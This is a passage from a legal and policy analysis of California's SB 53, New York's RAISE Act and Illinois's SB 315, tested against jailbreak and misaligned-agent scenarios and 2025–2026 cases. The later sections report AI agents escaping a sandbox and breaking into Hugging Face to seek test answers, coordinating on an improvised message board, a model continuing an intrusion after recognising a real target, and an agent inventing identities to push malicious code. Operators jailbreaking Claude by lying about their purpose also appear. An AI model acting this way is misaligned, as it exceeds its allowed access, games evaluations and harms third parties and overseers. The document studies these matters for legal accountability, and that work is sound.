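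The literal reading is therefore the better one, and it makes coverage depend on how closely the attacker supervises the model. A jailbreaker who gives an agent a list of targets and leaves it to run unattended provides no meaningful supervision, so the conduct clause applies. It doesn't apply if he approves each step. Many attackers will do something in between, and SB 53 contains no test for how much supervision is "meaningful". SB 1047's conduct clause, by comparison, covered models acting with "limited" oversight. The attacker's level of supervision has no bearing on how dangerous the model is or how careful its developer was, so it seems a poor basis for deciding whether the law applies.

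The conduct clause works rather better in the hospital example, where a jailbreaker orders the theft of records and the model disables equipment unasked. A court could treat the two acts separately, because the jailbreaker supervised the theft but not the disabling of the equipment, which killed the patients.

In practice, the gap matters less before a disaster than after one. Catastrophic risk concerns what might happen, so a developer whose model can carry out a cyberattack under supervision has good reason to test whether it could also do so alone, and the two sets of tests would overlap heavily. After an attack, the definition helps determine whether the developer must report it.

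### What developers must report

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

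Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm. It concerns misalignment, and the list has no equivalent for misuse. If a jailbroken model gives a man expert help with a pathogen and the police arrest him before he can release it, the developer need not report this because nobody was harmed. But the developer might have to report that a model tricked it into believing that the monitoring worked, even if nothing else had happened.

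The Assembly committee seems to have expected a broader reporting duty. It wrote that developers would have to notify law enforcement immediately of an incident such as "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". SB 53 does require a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a weapon that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories of critical safety incident.

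SB 53 also lets a Californian developer wait to report stolen model weights until the theft leads to an injury, whereas a signatory to the European Code of Practice has five days to report a theft, whether or not anyone is hurt. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines this kind of incident more broadly, to include thefts that lead to property damage. The difference between the two definitions may be deliberate, or it may be left over from the late amendments that narrowed the reporting duty.

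It is also unclear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialised". If a weapon that could have killed thousands kills five, a developer might say that no catastrophe occurred. The state could reply that the category covers any harm from the risk. This question does not arise in the test cases because each exceeds both thresholds.

A developer would have to report both the help with a weapon and the undirected attack as harm from a catastrophic risk, and perhaps the undirected attack as loss of control too. But if the attack had caused $500 million in damage and injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer.

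The duty to report is least certain for the directed attack. If the attacker used stolen weights, the developer would have to report the deaths. If he jailbroke the model through the ordinary service, the developer could argue that nobody had accessed or altered the weights, that no catastrophic risk as defined had materialised, and that it never lost control of the model because it could have closed his account. It would have an arguable case for not reporting, but few companies would want to rely on it in public after their model had helped to kill 60 people.

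A developer must ordinarily report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The office must also accept reports from the public. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

### Who must comply, and what it costs to disobey

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

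Every frontier developer must report incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and secure unreleased weights. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments.

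The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of these risks, normally every three months. This is an advantage over the EU's AI Act, which exempts research and testing and so may not cover a misaligned model before its release.

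SB 53 does not mention jailbreaks. They matter under the law only through the developer's description of its safeguards and of how outsiders check them. The law sets no standard that the safeguards must meet, and the Assembly committee called the approach "very light-touch". However, a developer must follow its own framework, so a precise promise about resistance to jailbreaks creates more legal risk for it than a vague one.

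The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which the legislature reduced from $10 million. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the property damage in any of the test cases. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are subject to it. For example, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

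In return, the state avoids most of the difficulties it would have faced under SB 1047. The attorney general does not have to prove that a violation caused any deaths, so the developer gains nothing by blaming a jailbreaker. But a developer that publishes the right documents, tells the truth and follows its framework owes no penalty under SB 53, even if its model causes many deaths. Victims must still sue under tort law, which SB 53 leaves intact. A published framework could help them as evidence of which precautions the developer itself thought necessary.

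Whistleblowers may also reveal evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller, specialised models, yet the law he signed has the same computing threshold and covers only general-purpose models, which excludes specialised biological models. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

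A person who spends a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards from a published model does not become a frontier developer. The original developer still has to consider the risk that someone will do this before releasing the model, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify.

### New York's first rule on other people's crimes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The version that passed, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), used SB 1047's term "critical harm" to mean at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention"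 in a way that would be a serious crime for a human. In the test cases, the $1.2 billion in damage would have met the threshold, but the 60 deaths would not.

The bill then dealt directly with the problem of superseding causes. If an "intervening human actor" inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only on three conditions:

- those activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm
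- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them
- better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

None of this applied to the undirected attack, which had no human attacker. It did apply to weapon help, where the developer would have had three ways to avoid responsibility. New York's rule thus expressly treated misuse more leniently than misalignment. The directed attack probably did not qualify as a critical harm at all, because its human supervisor intervened throughout.

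The word "probable" would have caused the most dispute. A developer would argue that an attack is possible but not probable, because hardly any of its millions of users want to commit mass murder. The state would answer that among so many users, somebody will probably try. In an ordinary negligence case, courts tend to ask only whether the crime was foreseeable, so the bill might have given developers more protection than they already had. The bill also required that the harm be reasonably preventable, which would have excused a developer if an attacker jailbroke its model despite the best available safeguards.

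An earlier draft, which the New York State Senate published as S6953-A, had a simpler test. Harm caused by a human attacker counted if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The test depended only on uplift, so good safeguards would not have changed the result. The draft also covered models acting with "limited" human intervention, which the version that passed changed to "no meaningful" intervention. Both changes helped developers mainly in misuse cases.

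The definition had more force in New York than it has in California, because the bill banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A ban on unreasonable risks is much closer to negligence than to "strict liability", the Future of Privacy Forum's term for it. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act* points out that the state could have sought these penalties before any critical harm occurred. In such a case, a court would have had to decide whether a crime nobody had yet committed was a probable and preventable consequence of releasing the model.

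### What survived in the final New York law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June version and replaces its definition of catastrophic risk with California's. It also drops the rule on intervening human actors and the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models.

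One leftover provision, also in the June version, allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, but it does not specify when that argument should succeed. The provision will rarely matter in a suit for penalties, because the attorney general need not show that anyone was harmed. In a negligence suit, the developer could blame the attacker even without it.

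Dropping the three conditions made it easier for help with weapons to count as a catastrophic risk, but with the ban gone, such a risk has fewer legal consequences. The new version also requires fewer warnings. The June bill treated "unauthorized use" of a model as a reportable incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would plausibly have included a foiled plot by someone who had jailbroken the model. The final law has the same four categories of incident as California's, so, as in California, the developer would not have to report the plot.

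New York did not qualify the evasion clause, although the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that evading control counts only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, those words limit the reporting of deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reproduces the evasion clause without them, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk identical. The qualifier would also have made the definition circular, since a catastrophic risk would have depended on an increase in catastrophic risk.

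New York's law is stricter than California's in other respects. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. This should help when investigators cannot yet tell whether an agent was jailbroken or acted on its own, because the developer must report without waiting to find out. Penalties rise to $3 million for violations after the first.

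A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will administer the law. The office can make rules and may consider requiring further information from developers. It might be able to use this power to ask about supervised attacks and foiled plots, which would reduce the gap in New York without a new statute.

### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, follow California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states' laws as using the same template.

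| | California (SB 53) | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, final | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Weapons | Expert-level help | Creation or use of a weapon | Expert-level help | Expert-level help |
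| Conduct without meaningful human involvement | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | As in California | As in California |
| Evading control | Included | Not a separate category | Included | Included |
| Special test for an intervening person's crime | None | Three conditions | None | None |
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
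| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

All three laws, which are in force or soon will be, share an easily missed weakness in how they cover cyberattacks supervised by humans. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as concerned with models that help users build weapons or commit cyberattacks. That description reflects what people fear, but the law's conduct clause covers cyberattacks only when they occur without meaningful human supervision.

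Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. Illinois is the first American state to require one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature had removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the details of the audit in its engrossed version, the text as it stood before the final votes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying. The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of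 receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor could therefore discover that a company had not run jailbreak tests or monitored its own agents as its framework promised. That would be useful in both scenarios, particularly because employees might otherwise be the only people who knew. But the audit only checks compliance with the framework, so a company could pass by following a weak one.

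The engrossed bill also lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), also uses the term "critical harm" and sets its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Such a definition can be used to limit liability as easily as to impose duties. If a state shielded developers from lawsuits over critical harm, families might still be able to sue over 60 deaths but not over 100. Families who couldn't sue the developer after a jailbreaker's attack would be left with a claim against a criminal who probably has no money. If no person had directed the attack, they would have lost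 the only defendant likely to be both at fault and able to pay.

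## Jailbroken models in practice and in court, 2025 to 2026

A smaller version of the directed attack has already happened. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

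The operators deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimates that the model then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets, approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If the longer reviews went with the longer jobs, people spent about 3 to 6 percent as much time as the model.

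### Was the oversight meaningful?

The campaign caused far fewer than 50 deaths. If the same group had used the same methods on a power grid and killed 60 people, the cyberattack would count under SB 53's conduct clause, which New York and Illinois copied, only if the model had acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The state could quote Anthropic's summary, which says that Claude worked "with minimal human oversight", while the developer could quote a heading a few pages later that describes the operations as autonomous "with human supervision".

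The developer has the better argument, because the operators spent what little time they gave the attack at the points where they could have stopped it. European data protection regulators face a similar question when a person signs off on a computer's decision, and their guidance treats that person's involvement as meaningful if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. These operators had the authority and competence. They also had good reason to pay attention, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work.

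A court might still apply the clause to harm Claude did between two approvals, as in the hospital example. The clause may also cover more cases as models become more reliable, since attackers will have less reason to check the models' work.

Espionage raises a separate problem with measuring the harm. SB 53's threshold counts damage to property or its loss, but a company still has its files after someone copies them. A campaign could therefore cost its victims billions in lost commercial secrets and arguably not reach the threshold.

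SB 53 was not yet in force in September 2025. Even if it had been, it probably would not have required Anthropic to report the incident, because nobody was hurt, nobody accessed the model's weights, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic. The public learned about the best-documented case of AI misuse because Anthropic chose to publish it.

### What the 2026 cases add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals and lone individuals were using the Chinese group's methods. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but some supervised the steps in between less closely. One actor, whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used agents to test whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until they no longer did. The human operator stepped in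 mainly to refine the agents' instructions. A court could more easily find that nobody meaningfully supervised the rebuilding, though a person still directed the attacks.

In another case, extortionists stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who checked only the developer's account records would have found the name of the company whose key was stolen.

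The weapons cases show a gap in the statutes. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. If such a rocket killed 60 people, SB 53 probably would not cover the deaths. Its weapons clause covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its conduct clause would not apply because people built and fired the rocket. SB 1047's catch-all clause might have covered them.

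#### Scientists who may intend no harm

The biological cases are harder to judge because the users' intentions are unclear. Anthropic describes five, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. One group sought a grant to alter chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work might help produce a vaccine or a weapon. The applicants presented it as civilian research but planned to do it at a military institute.

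American law makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon, but not for genuine research or other peaceful purposes. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove what the research was for, and the scientist may not know. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of employees thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A government could run a weapons programme in which the person typing questions into an AI model has no criminal intent.

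Anthropic could ban users without proving a crime. It banned several of the scientists for using Claude from countries where it offers no service, which broke its rules whatever they intended. A ban is quicker than a prosecution but much weaker. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya request was back within days. The company also has to decide for itself which research is too dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that AI companies end up making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

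When Claude would refuse a question, the same platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company. A developer facing a negligence claim could use this as evidence that attackers can turn to another model.

### The user's guilt

A person who jailbreaks a model in order to kill people commits the same crimes as someone who uses any other tool. If the model helps him with a biological weapon, he is guilty of murder and of offences involving biological weapons. If he directs the model to carry out an intrusion, he is still liable for it, because a federal statute treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself.

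The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also applies to the attack on the victims' computers. It forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation, and intentionally damaging one by knowingly sending it code or commands. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and victims can sue. It is of little use against the Chinese operators, however, because they are unlikely ever to appear in an American court.

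### Is the jailbreak itself illegal?

Usually no one needs to answer this question, because the later crime is far more serious. It matters if the police catch someone before he does any harm, or if the person is a researcher who was testing the safeguards.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to people who trick a machine learning service through its ordinary query box. At the time, courts disagreed about when a person with permission to use a computer "exceeds authorized access". Four federal appeals courts thought breaking the terms of service could be enough, while three thought the person had to get around a technical barrier to reach information that was off limits. The paper found that merely fooling a model was unlikely to be an offence on either view, because the user gets past no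 login or other barrier and the system gives a wrong answer but is not damaged.

The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading, which it did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use at work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law prohibits entering forbidden parts of a computer, not entering permitted parts for a bad reason.

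An ordinary jailbreak is therefore probably not a federal hacking offence. The user has an account, types text and receives text. Some doubt remains, because the Court did not decide whether a contract can make part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. Siva Kumar and colleagues also assumed terms of service that did not cover tricking the model, whereas OpenAI's current terms prohibit bypassing its safety measures. A prosecutor could argue that a model's refusal is a barrier, although a refusal does not separate one part of a computer from another, and a jailbroken model usually composes a new answer rather than opening a locked file. The case against the extortionists with the stolen key is much easier, since they had no permission to use the service.

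A jailbreak normally breaches the user's contract with the developer. The developer can close the account and in theory sue, but it would have trouble proving a loss, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter someone planning mass murder.

### Protecting people who test safeguards

Good-faith testers have more to lose from such threats than criminals do. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also concerns security flaws, and a chatbot's willingness to give dangerous medical advice may not count as a security flaw.

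In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The same year, researchers asked for an exemption from the federal ban on circumventing copyright protections. The Copyright Office advised against it, reasoning that their difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than the ban. New legislation or a voluntary promise from developers would therefore help researchers more than a change to copyright law.

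Any such protection has to distinguish researchers from people who pretend to be researchers. The Chinese operators told Claude that they were doing defensive security testing, so they could have claimed a safe harbour that depended only on a user's stated purpose. It would have to depend on something harder to fake, such as registering in advance or reporting results promptly. Krook's proposed offence of knowingly bypassing a model's guardrails would need a similar exception, or it would criminalise the testers that developers and regulators rely on.

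### Misuse as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In the leading case on a developer's liability for misuse, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Adam had died by suicide earlier that year after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him information about methods.

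OpenAI answered in November that a full reading of the conversations shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. In its filing, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI's lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

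The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the very way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The family says that OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and tendency to flatter users. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that an OpenAI developer has called the model "insufficiently aligned". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

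The two sides describe the same conversations, one as misuse and the other as something close to misalignment. The label should matter less than OpenAI's answer suggests. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse of a product is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safeguards, which suggests that it foresaw some of them trying. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages if the jury thinks the user was partly to blame.

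OpenAI's stronger argument is about causation. Courts have traditionally held, with exceptions, that suicide breaks the causal chain between a defendant's negligence and the death. The warnings and Raine's medical history also help OpenAI argue that he would have died anyway. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence claims of this kind will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

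Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person. A developer can therefore still blame the jailbreaker in the directed attack, but in the undirected attack it cannot defend itself by arguing that the misaligned model acted autonomously.

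No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence. In February 2026 a judge ordered the Californian suits, including *Raine*, to be coordinated as the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order and the motion behind it. A single court in San Francisco will handle questions the suits have in common, such as whether GPT-4o was defective, but the order does not decide any of them.

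### Victims who never used the chatbot

Raine was both the user and the victim, so his case is a poor guide to how courts would treat a massacre. Suits over a user's attack on someone else are more informative. One of the coordinated cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. His own estate brought a separate suit in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that its overlap with the state case did not justify waiting.

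A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer still to the misuse test cases. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack in which he killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In reply, the widow argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The trial court in *Garcia*, the early chatbot case, was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but other courts do not have to agree.

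OpenAI's first argument would be harder to make about a mass shooting in Canada. According to the Miami Herald, relatives of the victims allege that OpenAI had known for eight months that someone was using ChatGPT to prepare the attack and never told the police. If they can prove that, they will have shown that OpenAI foresaw this particular attack, and they will not need to show that a crime of this general kind was foreseeable.

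Rulings in these cases would partly apply to mass harm. They could settle whether a chatbot is a product, whether its answers are protected speech and when a developer must warn the police. They will reveal little about uplift, which is central to cases where a chatbot helps someone build a weapon. A gunman needs no scientific training, so the dispute is about whether a chatbot encouraged him or improved his plan.

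In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of one of 39 people an Islamic State gunman killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Victims of an attack planned with a jailbroken model would probably fail for the same reason if they accused the developer of aiding the attacker. *Taamneh* does not prevent them from suing for negligence, and a model that writes an attacker a custom plan helps him more than a website that hosts his videos.

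### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general have found a way around some of these problems. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the claim that ChatGPT is a defective product as the most consequential part, because a court that accepted it would expose OpenAI to liability far beyond this case. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting. To convict a company, prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove that someone who works for it had a guilty mind.

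Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege under consumer protection law that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and helps users plan violence, including mass shootings. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young users and would work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

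The same complaints cover misalignment. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users. They say the danger to teenagers and the wider public was foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested ChatGPT.

A claim about misleading statements has a large advantage in both scenarios because the state mainly has to prove that the company deceived consumers about safety. The state usually doesn't have to show that a particular jailbreak or malfunction led to a particular death, and the company can't use an attacker's crime as a defense. But a developer that describes its safeguards modestly is less exposed to liability, even if the safeguards are weak. The claim also protects the public only indirectly, since the bystanders in the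 test cases never relied on anything OpenAI said.

These suits may end without a ruling on any of these issues. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and adopt new safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to young people on its social networks. A similar settlement could change how OpenAI runs ChatGPT without setting a precedent for anyone else.

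### When the developer has no control

In most of these cases, the developer runs the model, so it has records of the conversations, can close accounts and can improve its safeguards for everyone at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all three. Riedl and Desai point out that if a well-trained model refuses a malicious user, he can turn to a base model, which never had safety training, provided he has the hardware and skill to run it. He can also retrain a published model that did have safety training until it stops refusing.

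This is not hacking in the legal sense, because he is working on a copy on his own computer. The developer's licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer will rarely know he has broken it. If he goes on to kill people, he is as guilty as any other attacker, but nobody was in a position to notice him. One of the Chinese users in Anthropic's September report had connected his software for planning attacks on air defences to a model he ran on an internal network. Anthropic could ban his account but could do nothing about the other model.

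Claims against the developer also change. A suit like the Canadian one, based on what a company knew about a particular user, is almost impossible if the company never sees its users. But the company also cannot defend itself as OpenAI does in *Raine*, by producing the conversations and counting the warnings. It would have to argue instead that the attacker altered the product. Under the same Californian jury instructions, that defence also fails if the alteration was reasonably foreseeable, and people have been removing the safeguards from published models for years.

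The victims' best case would therefore be about the decision to publish the model. They would argue that the developer knew, or should have known, what the model could do without safeguards, and that the developer could not recall it once it was published. The developer would reply that open models have benefits and that the attacker could have used other models. Even if the victims won, the court could only award money or restrain future releases.

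## The AI agents that hacked other companies in summer 2026

In July 2026 AI agents carried out something close to the undirected attack, though on a far smaller scale and without hurting anyone. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and confined them to a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents got out, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

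OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the main intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release that same week, played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they improvised a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

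The agents obtained some private data and internal credentials, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also got into four accounts on other services. None of this improved their test scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

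OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

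### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the partner that supplied the test environment. While looking for fictional targets, they attacked real ones.

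The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but continued and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

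Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In Shah and colleagues' terms, most of them look like mistakes, since the models were following instructions in what they took to be a simulation. The Opus 4.7 runs are harder to classify that way because in two of the four, the model decided, at best by a convenient mistake, that the real company must be part of the exercise.

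The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given its test agents internet access. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that between 25 and 28 July, agents running Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. One agent invented identities to try to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The tests began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Meta has also disclosed an incident, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

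All these agents had been asked to hack something or were at least taking part in a security test. In the undirected test case, the user's task is lawful and unrelated to hacking. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite the nearest real example, which is less dramatic. An independent laboratory found that as early as March, agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks had started probing public data providers for security weaknesses when the normal way of getting the data failed.

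### Why California did not require a report

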